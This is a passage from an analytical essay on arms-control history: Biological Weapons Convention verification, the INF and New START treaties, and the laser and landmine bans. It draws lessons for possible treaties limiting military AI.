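Critics replied that imperfect visits would still have made cheating riskier, and that no treaty catches every violation. Russia had not helped, pressing for lists and quantity limits that many delegates considered loopholes. The talks needed consensus, so the American refusal ended them. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings for CBW Events, notes that several delegations had wanted to carry on without the United States.

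Inspectors would have had a hard job in any case, because the convention bans materials according to their purpose. A party may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in types and quantities that fit that use. The ban therefore covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, but inspectors would have to judge what the owner intends. The Acheson–Lilienthal solution, a ban on all dangerous facilities in national hands, isn't available here because the same equipment makes medicines and weapons. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that a growing number of experts think true verification may be impossible.

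### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had blocked verification in 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Nobody published a plan. A month later, an official statement by the United States (2025) instead described the system as "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools". In December Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, came to Geneva to explain it at a lunchtime event. The first question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, notice worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA.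 He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but didn't connect it to AI, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The United States submitted no working paper.

Russia gave up nothing by offering this praise. The convention's annual meeting opened on the day of DiNanno's talk, and Russia's procedural objections about the role of observers ended all substantive business within hours.

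Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect and compare information. If software could spot suspicious patterns in scientific papers and equipment sales, it would make detection more likely without exposing the inside of anyone's laboratory, much as satellites did for missiles. But the software would have little to analyse if a closed military institute published nothing and bought its equipment at home.

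### The talks in 2026

Verification is back on the agenda mainly because the parties set up a working group in 2022. Russia's accusation that the United States and Ukraine were developing germ weapons helped revive the subject, according to Arms Control Today (2024). The group's main proposal on verification is modest. The next review conference, in 2027, would create another group to study the question, at a cost of about $600,000 a year, or roughly 30 per cent of the convention's present budget.

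Delegates broadly accepted this idea by February 2026, but disagreed about what the new group should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States wanted to confine the group to the bans on having germ weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many others wanted a wider scope. In August, American delegates also questioned the words "legally-binding". Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had recently objected to the report's overall direction. His detailed accounts of both sessions do not mention Trump's AI system.

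By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The unsettled text included the hardest questions, and any party could still reject the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December the process "risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December. In a message to the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years but still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

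### What an unverified ban can still do

The Soviet case supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a government's signature is weak evidence of what it will do when the activity is easy to hide and has civilian uses. Military software has both features, though some of it may be easier to check than germs. The Soviet Union and Russia also broke missile treaties, but other countries could detect a missile test from far away.

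Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an agreement against using AI to make germ weapons as disconnected from reality. The convention itself has a better record. Germ weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit. Even American officials who dislike most arms control praise it. Rubio (2025), in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, called the ban a "fundamental cornerstone" of peace and security.

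It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, because most governments may never have wanted these weapons. South Africa was a party when it started a small programme in the 1980s, and Iraq had signed but not ratified when it built a larger one. But no government today openly claims a right to germ weapons, though several claim a right to nuclear ones. The Soviet Union hid its programme at considerable expense, although it could have withdrawn from the convention on three months' notice. Its leaders evidently thought that being known to have the weapons would harm them. And because the weapons were illegal, Bush and Thatcher could demand that Gorbachev stop, rather than just ask him to negotiate.

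The ban also did little harm to the countries that obeyed it. The United States had decided to give up its germ weapons before the treaty existed, and its nuclear arsenal still deterred an attack, so Soviet cheating left it only slightly worse off. But an army that gave up autonomous drones while its enemy secretly kept them could lose a war. Governments could therefore more safely accept an unverified ban on uses of AI that their armed forces do not want, such as letting software launch nuclear weapons, than one on the drones they are buying now.

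## The INF and New START treaties, agreed, inspected and lost

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many of the banned missiles as the United States, and its negotiators had walked out of talks about them four years earlier.

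### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. The SALT agreements did not limit it. West European leaders worried that an American president would not risk American cities to answer an attack on theirs.

NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. It would deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and in the meantime the United States would offer to negotiate. The deployment would include 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that Soviet leaders feared could destroy their command posts with only minutes of warning.

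In November 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel all 572 planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control, had pushed for it. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, thought it absurd to expect Moscow to give up missiles it had already paid for in exchange for the cancellation of missiles that did not yet exist. Many people in Europe and Washington concluded that the proposal's sponsors wanted Moscow to refuse, so that NATO could deploy its missiles and blame the Soviets, though Reagan himself seems to have meant the offer sincerely.

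| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | United States: none on either side | Moscow refused |
| July 1982 | Two negotiators, privately: 75 launchers each in Europe, no Pershing IIs, 90 Soviet launchers in Asia | Both governments refused |
| December 1982 | Soviet Union: no American missiles, and 162 Soviet ones in Europe to match Britain and France | Washington refused |
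| October 1986 | Reykjavik: none in Europe, 100 warheads each elsewhere | Blocked by the dispute over space defences |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty: none anywhere, shorter-range missiles included | Both ratified |

The table ends close to where it began, so it is tempting to say that Moscow should have accepted in 1981. Suppose that Moscow gets 4 if it keeps its missiles and NATO fails to deploy, 3 if neither side has any, and 2 if both do. If d is the chance that NATO will really deploy, refusing pays on average

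4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d,

and accepting pays 3. Moscow should accept only when d is at least 0.5. In 1981 it had reason to think d was lower. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn that October, and several of the governments that had to host them were shaky.

The gamble failed when the West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the next day. By then d was 1, and on these numbers Moscow should have accepted the zero option at once, but it took four more years to do so.

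### From the walkout to Reykjavik

The first move back towards negotiation came before Gorbachev took power. On 16 January 1984 Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire ten months earlier, spoke about the two countries' common interests. He imagined a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding much to talk about. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argued that the change was real and owed a good deal to Reagan's alarm in late 1983 at how easily a nuclear war might start. Sceptics point out that 1984 was an election year. In January 1985 Konstantin Chernenko's government agreed to new talks covering long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons together.

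Gorbachev became leader on 11 March 1985, the day before those talks opened. At their first summit, that November, he and Reagan declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they came close to agreeing on far larger cuts. Gorbachev dropped the earlier Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, and accepted zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe. But he treated everything as one package, which required the United States to confine its research on space-based missile defence to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan would not agree, and the summit ended without a deal.

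On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would settle the intermediate-range missiles separately. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, had called for this at a Moscow conference two weeks before. Sakharov thought the American missile shield would never work well and that Congress would lose interest in it if relations improved. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev privately gave him similar advice. In April Gorbachev offered to scrap shorter-range missiles too, including the SS-23, which Soviet generals said flew only 400 kilometres and therefore fell outside the ban. In July he gave up the last 100 warheads in Asia.

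### Why Moscow agreed

Supporters of the deployments have good evidence. Gorbachev compared the Pershing IIs to a pistol at his country's temple, according to notes his aide Anatoly Chernyaev took while Moscow was preparing for Reykjavik, which the National Security Archive later published. Without these missiles, which unlike Safeguard were already deployed, the United States would have had nothing comparable to trade.

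The same notes support an economic explanation. Gorbachev warned his colleagues that without an agreement they would be drawn into an arms race they would lose, because the country was already at the limit of its capabilities. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that relative decline left Soviet leaders little choice but to retreat. The fall in oil prices in 1986 added to the economic strain. But intermediate-range missiles were a small part of the military budget, and destroying them cost money. Gorbachev hoped to avoid the cost of the next round of the arms race, which a treaty on these missiles would prevent only indirectly.

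Archival evidence gives little support to the popular American view that Reagan's space shield won Soviet concessions on arms control. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) draws on the papers of a Soviet official who had worked on arms control. It finds that the programme did not push Moscow into concessions and mostly got in the way of them, as it did at Reykjavik. Soviet scientists had told the leadership that they could counter a shield at a fraction of its cost.

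The Pershing deployments probably explain why Moscow wanted a deal, and the change of leader explains why it came when it did and on terms so close to Washington's. Chernenko faced the same missiles and much the same slow growth, but he kept the old terms when he went back to the table. Several of Gorbachev's concessions, such as leaving the British and French missiles out of the treaty or letting in inspectors, saved no money, and an earlier leader could have made them. Gorbachev's memoirs describe the original decision to deploy the SS-20 as reckless, which the men who made it were unlikely to say.

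Reagan's change of tone mattered at the end, because Washington still had to accept the deal once the Soviets agreed to it. Richard Nixon, Henry Kissinger and General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe, criticised the emerging treaty. They argued that the American missiles tied the United States to Europe's defence and so were needed whether or not the Soviet ones existed. Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

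This is only one case, and hardly anyone saw it coming in 1983. A government that wants limits on military AI can't control when a leader like Gorbachev takes power in a rival state, but it can keep a serious offer open, as Washington did from 1981, even if some of the people who drafted that offer hoped Moscow would refuse it.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave each side three years to destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States destroyed 846, including 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles. Crews burned the rocket stages, blew them up or cut them apart while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty let each side remove the guidance systems and nuclear warheads first, and did not require either side to destroy the warheads.

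Inspectors first checked the lists of missiles and bases that the two governments had exchanged. They could then make short-notice visits to the listed sites, at most 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for five more. After 2001 the treaty still banned the missiles but no longer provided for inspections.

Each side could also keep up to 30 people at one of the other's factories. The Americans watched the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20 from outside. Inspectors measured vehicles as they left, X-rayed part of the missile inside its canister, and could have up to eight canisters opened each year. These checks let them tell the two missiles apart without learning much about how the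 SS-25 worked. Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing stages.

The arrangement shows how negotiators can reduce k, the sensitivity of whatever surrounds the banned weapon. They put the inspection at the factory gate instead of inside the workshop, and they limited what the X-ray machine could image. Even so, the two sides argued over the machine in 1990, and some missiles left Votkinsk before the dispute ended.

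Early in 1987 Washington proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, which it had long assumed Moscow would refuse. When Moscow seemed ready to accept, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors in their buildings might see their own secrets, and the administration narrowed its proposal. This was easier because the treaty would ban the missiles completely. A single missile found anywhere would prove a violation, whereas under a limit of, say, 100 missiles, inspectors would have to count them all.

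### The 9M729

According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a cruise missile that violated the INF Treaty twenty years after the treaty came into force. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in July 2014 but did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described the tests in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. By his account, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Neither test looked like a violation alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

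Russia denied that any such missile existed until the Americans named it, then said its range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile container near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container. An inspector checking a drone for forbidden software would have the same problem.

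Moscow, in turn, complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington replied that the launchers were not configured to fire them, and that drones that return to base are not missiles. Moscow's argument about drones remains persuasive, because diplomats in 1987 defined a cruise missile as an unmanned craft that flies by aerodynamic lift to deliver a weapon, without considering aircraft that could return.

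Both governments also disliked the treaty for a strategic reason, because it bound nobody else. Vladimir Putin complained about this in 2007, when several of Russia's neighbours already had missiles of the kind the treaty banned. American commanders worried about China, most of whose missiles were of types the treaty would have forbidden. When Donald Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, he mentioned China as well as Russian cheating. The United States gave formal notice on 1 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

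Sixteen days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. The launcher was from the same family as those in Romania, which strengthened Russia's complaint about them. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in August 2025. Two months later Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, Russia's claim that the missile's range was 480 kilometres was false.

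The United States detected the violation without inspectors, but complained about it for more than four years before acting. American agencies kept most of their evidence secret to protect their sources, so allies took a long time to be convinced. In the earlier example, p was high and q, the chance that detection leads to a response, was low.

### New START, suspended and expired

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Each side could check the other through up to 18 inspections a year and a constant exchange of data. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

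New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. His security concern had some basis, since Ukrainian drones had hit a Russian bomber base two months earlier. This was a wartime case of the transparency-security trade-off, because an inspector's report might help an attacker find targets. But the treaty did not provide for suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid. The United States then stopped sharing its own data.

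Russia said it would still keep to the caps. Without inspections, nobody outside Russia could be sure it was doing so, and the State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides informally observe New START's caps for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called the proposal a good idea but never formally replied, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to DW (2026), Trump had said in January that "if it expires, it expires", and hours after it did, he called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". He wanted a new and better treaty.

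Six days later Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the caps for as long as the United States did. This is at most a conditional political commitment. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a joint six-month version, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an informal extension was hard to imagine. The two countries' armed forces agreed to restore a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021.

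### Nine months without negotiations

Washington and Moscow disagree about which countries and weapons a new agreement should cover. The day after New START expired, the American under secretary Thomas DiNanno told diplomats in Geneva that a new agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, and called Russia's lead in short-range ones an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted it to address China's build-up. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not take part "at this stage", because the two largest arsenals had to shrink first. Trump had told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. But in July, according to Lenta.ru, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, again said that arms control must include all three countries.

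Russian officials have been inconsistent in a different way. Peskov said in September that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for the subject, has been much less enthusiastic. In June he said that Washington would first have to change its policy toward Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In October he said that he saw no preconditions in place for a dialogue, and that contact was limited to occasional meetings at UN events, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, raised another obstacle in September when he complained of American plans to put weapons in orbit, according to Izvestia.

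This resembles the Soviet position before February 1987, when Moscow would not make an agreement on one class of missile without one on space defences too. Peskov may speak for a president who wants to look willing, and Ryabkov for a ministry that wants concessions on Ukraine first. The two statements could also be part of a single bargaining position.

For a few days in November, it looked as though AI might be the exception. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that officials from the three countries were holding talks ahead of the Shenzhen summit on limiting AI in nuclear command. They reportedly chose the subject because they might agree on it, after Ukraine and Korea dropped off the agenda. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons,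 so only Russia's participation would have been new.

The declaration of 19 November does not mention AI. Its four points, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. On nuclear war, the three leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but gave no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the accompanying sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won, to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, and Trump said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

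The next day Ryabkov told reporters that the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with Washington or with both countries (RIA Novosti). He also thought it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing (Kommersant). That view could one day bring AI, which he did not mention, into a negotiation, but it could equally give Moscow another reason to delay one.

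So there are no talks on a successor treaty, and therefore none that cover AI. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, blames Trump for turning down Putin's offer, and notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he urges the five powers to freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. That would be an easy first step, but nobody could verify the promise about warheads without inspectors.

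### Whether either country keeps limits that hurt

American sceptics say Russia abides by limits only while they suit it. Russian officials say the same of the United States. Gatilov told Sputnik in July that New START lapsed because Washington wanted to be free to expand its deployed arsenal.

| Treaty | In force | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972–2002 | Built an illegal radar, later agreed to dismantle it | Withdrew with notice |
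| INF | 1988–2019 | Destroyed 1,846 missiles, later built a banned one | Destroyed 846, withdrew with notice |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Suspended inspections, said it kept the caps | Stopped sharing data in reply, let the caps lapse |

Taken literally, neither accusation is easy to test, because a critic can always say that a government which keeps a treaty must be benefiting from it. The useful cases are those in which a limit had become a burden, and both countries have kept such limits, at least for a while. The Soviet Union scrapped 239 SS-23s that its army wanted to keep and believed were legal. The United States kept obeying the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of cheating, while China built missiles that Americans could not match on land.

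Russia's observance of the New START caps is weaker evidence that treaties can restrain it than it seems, because adding warheads would have invited the United States, which has many in storage, to do the same. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for Washington, told senators in February that Russia could move ahead quickly if both sides began adding warheads to their missiles. If she is right, Russia's offer to wait a year before adding warheads was more valuable to the United States than Trump's silence suggested.

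Over decades both accusations look fair. Each country stopped accepting limits when its military needs changed, and each had a grievance ready. But the United States used withdrawal clauses and announced the date, and six months' notice gives a rival time to prepare. Moscow broke the INF Treaty in secret and denied it, as it had done on a far larger scale with biological weapons, and a rival deceived in this way may not know it needs to prepare. Russia's complaints about launchers and drones raise real questions of definition, but they do not describe anything comparable to a hidden missile programme.

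The notice gives less protection if the departing side can rebuild quickly. After leaving the INF Treaty, the United States took almost five years to send abroad a launcher for missiles the treaty had banned, because it had destroyed the old ones and closed their production lines. The launcher went to the Philippines in April 2024. A ban on software that picks targets would leave the drones and the factories in place, so an army could reinstall the software soon after its government left the treaty, or while it was still a party.

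## Blinding lasers and landmines, with the great powers and without them

The INF and New START treaties were bargains between two governments. Decisions under the CCW, the convention that hosts the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, need the agreement of all its parties. When the parties met in Vienna in September 1995 to review the convention, they agreed in less than three weeks to ban blinding lasers, and China, Russia and the United States all later ratified the ban. But they deadlocked on landmines. The rules they adopted in May 1996 were so mild that Canada and other governments went outside the CCW to write a much stricter treaty, which none of the three powers has joined.

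### The laser protocol

A laser far too weak to burn a soldier's skin can destroy the retina, because the lens of the eye focuses the beam on a tiny spot. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were testing them as weapons. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then spent several years discussing it with doctors, lawyers and military officers.

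Protocol IV of the CCW forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. To count under the protocol, the blindness must be incurable and so severe that the victim, using both eyes, could not read the largest letter on an eye chart.

The protocol leaves a lot legal. Armies can keep rangefinders and bomb-guidance lasers, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. They can attack cameras and gunsights with lasers, and the protocol does not protect the eyes of a soldier looking through binoculars. They can also use dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. A state can even develop and stockpile blinding lasers, as long as it never uses them or passes them on. The Red Cross had wanted to forbid deliberate blinding with any laser, but the United States objected, and the final text bans only one type of weapon.

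The Pentagon had opposed any ban until a few weeks before the conference. In 1988 the US Army's lawyers had concluded that lasers aimed at people were lawful, partly because they considered blinding an enemy no worse than killing him, which the law allows. Officers also worried that a ban would expose crews using ordinary laser rangefinders to accusations of war crimes. By the summer of 1995 the Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, whose official purpose was to disable enemy sights.

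On 1 September 1995 William Perry, the secretary of defense, announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to blind. The campaign group Human Rights Watch had published details of the American programmes that May, and veterans' organisations and members of Congress had taken up the cause. The Pentagon also had a selfish reason to agree. Blinding lasers were fairly cheap, and a Chinese state company had begun advertising one, the ZM-87, whose brochure listed injuring enemy eyes among its uses. American pilots and gunners depended heavily on their sight, and the United States already had better lethal weapons than most of its possible enemies.

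The Army cancelled the rifle laser that October. The Chinese company reportedly made about 22 ZM-87s and stopped in 2000. China ratified the protocol in 1998 and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not ratify it until 2009.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that bans tend to succeed when a weapon is not very effective or when armies have other ways to do the same job. On that view, the great powers accepted the protocol because they were giving up so little. This is largely right, since no army's war plans depended on blinding people and the Americans cancelled only a small order for a weapon their troops did not yet rely on. But the Army had wanted the rifle laser enough to pay for it, and its lawyers had defended such weapons for years, so even a weapon of modest value can have a government fighting for it until somebody makes that government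 weigh the drawbacks.

Since then, nobody has publicly documented a party using a banned laser in battle. The Russian navy has fitted some warships with a dazzler called Filin, which its makers say disorients people temporarily, and in November 2025 Britain's defence secretary accused a Russian spy ship of shining lasers at British pilots. Both uses would be compatible with the protocol if the effects were temporary. Russia seems to be complying, although the protocol allows most of what it would want to do with a laser.

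### The mine protocol of 1996

Landmines were harder to limit because armies already had millions of them. An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or touches a tripwire. Minefields were killing civilians in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, often years after the fighting had moved on.

The CCW's original 1980 protocol on mines did little about this and did not apply to civil wars. The amended version, adopted on 3 May 1996 after two further sessions, does. It requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. If an army scatters them from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Mines that do not destroy themselves remain legal in fenced, marked and guarded fields. States could put off the technical improvements for nine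 years, a concession to countries such as Russia and China with large stocks of older mines.

The consensus rule explains much of this mildness. Suppose possible rules run from 0, no limit, to 10, a total ban. If Canada will accept up to 10, the United States up to 5 and Russia up to 2, nothing stricter than 2 can pass. Canada and like-minded states can adopt 10 among themselves, but Russia won't join them. The weak protocol already existed, however, so it remained in place when these states left the CCW talks in 1996. China, the United States and Russia all eventually ratified it.

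### The Ottawa treaty

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At its close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes a partnership with campaigners and a coalition of small and middle powers that deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies, which require consensus.

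The final negotiations on the landmine ban took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority of delegations decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for anti-personnel mines packed with anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton kept the United States out of the treaty. Boris Yeltsin said that October that Russia would sign, but it never did.

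On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. They cannot attach reservations to opt out of particular duties.

Most figures on the treaty's effects come from Landmine Monitor, the annual research report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign wants the treaty to succeed, but its researchers also publish unfavorable figures.

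| | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Members' stockpiles | – | Over 55 million mines destroyed by 94 states |
| Producers | More than 50 countries | 12 listed in 2025, 4 of them apparently active |
| States and areas with mined land | 99 in 1999 | 57 in 2024 |
| Recorded casualties a year | About 9,200 in 1999, under 3,500 in 2013 | 6,929 in 2025 |

The treaty's effect is clearest in the stockpiles. Without it, most of those 55 million mines would probably have sat in warehouses, but some would have ended up in civil wars. Clearance also continues, and in 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

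Casualties are a poorer measure because they depend heavily on which wars are being fought and include people hurt by other leftover explosives. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2020 and that 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the total. That is plainly true of Myanmar, where both sides lay mines, but in Syria most of the increase came from people returning home after the war to uncleared land.

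The treaty has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves each year, and any member can ask another to explain a suspected violation. In July 2025 Thailand used this procedure against Cambodia after new-looking mines maimed Thai soldiers on the two countries' border. Cambodia replied in October and denied laying them, so the procedure produced an exchange of letters but no finding. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, and neither has finished.

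### Whether outsiders changed their conduct

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argued that a treaty can change how states behave even when the strongest ones stay outside. The United States is the best evidence for this. It laid almost no anti-personnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991, and it moved its stored mines out of Norway, Italy and Spain, which had joined the mine ban treaty. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to export such mines or to help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty forbids.

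But some of the American restraint came before the treaty, since Congress and the first Bush administration had stopped exports in 1992. The United States also fought most of its later wars with air power, against enemies who were unlikely to overrun its positions, so it gave up little by leaving mines in storage. In November and December 2024, when Ukraine was short of infantry, the United States sent it anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025) says this seemingly reversed the export policy and contradicted the 2022 promise.

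China also exports far fewer mines than it once did. Campaigners used to estimate its stock at 110 million, but a Chinese official has put it below five million. The treaty may have contributed to that reduction, but old mines also become unreliable, and the Chinese army has had no major war in which to use them.

Votes at the United Nations are even weaker evidence, because a government can vote for a resolution without changing what it does. The General Assembly has supported the mine ban every year, by 142 votes to none in 1997 and by 173 to one in 2024. Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022, while its army has laid more mines and forced villagers to walk ahead of its troops through minefields.

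Russia cast the only vote against in 2024. Its troops laid mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty came into force, and they have used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022. Landmine Monitor calls this the most widespread use of these weapons in decades. One of the types, the POM-3, has a seismic sensor. Russia first displayed it in 2021, long after most countries had stopped developing new mines. Human Rights Watch verified footage of Russian drones dropping small plastic mines in residential parts of Kherson. A resident said some arrived inside plastic bags, possibly as a disguise. Global Rift says Ukraine's national platform for mine clearance reported in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres of the country might be contaminated by mines and other explosives.

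Russia is a party to the amended CCW protocol, which forbids aiming mines at civilians, but that has not restrained it either. This weakens the argument critics of the Ottawa treaty could make, that Russia acts as it does because it was left outside that treaty. In November 2024 Ukraine and 45 other delegations submitted a paper to the CCW expressing grave concern about Russia's failure to comply. Negotiators had weakened the 1996 text to keep Russia's support, yet Russia appears to have ignored it in its largest war since then.

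The two powers' records suggest that a state outside a ban respects it if using the weapon would bring more embarrassment than advantage. Mines offered the United States little advantage in Afghanistan and Iraq, and using them would have upset allies. Russia needed to hold a very long front against a counter-attack, and 47 governments had already condemned its use of mines in the invasion without getting it to stop.

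### The neighbours leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

A simple calculation shows why these five left while members such as Canada stayed. Let h be what a country gains from membership, such as safer civilians and good relations with other members. Let m be what it would lose in a war by having no mines against an enemy that has them, and w the chance of such a war. Membership is worthwhile when

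h ≥ wm.

If h is 1 and m is 5, a country should stay as long as it puts the chance of war at 20 per cent or less. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised w for Finland far more than for Canada. If a weapon were ten times as useful, with an m of 50, membership would become unattractive once the chance of war passed 2 per cent.

The countries' own armed forces had not thought anti-personnel mines had much military value. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against leaving the treaty, and its commander said other weapons were more effective and mines did little against mechanised infantry. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the army could defend the country without withdrawing from the treaty. The Finnish forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard these mines as a critical capability. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off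 by remote control.

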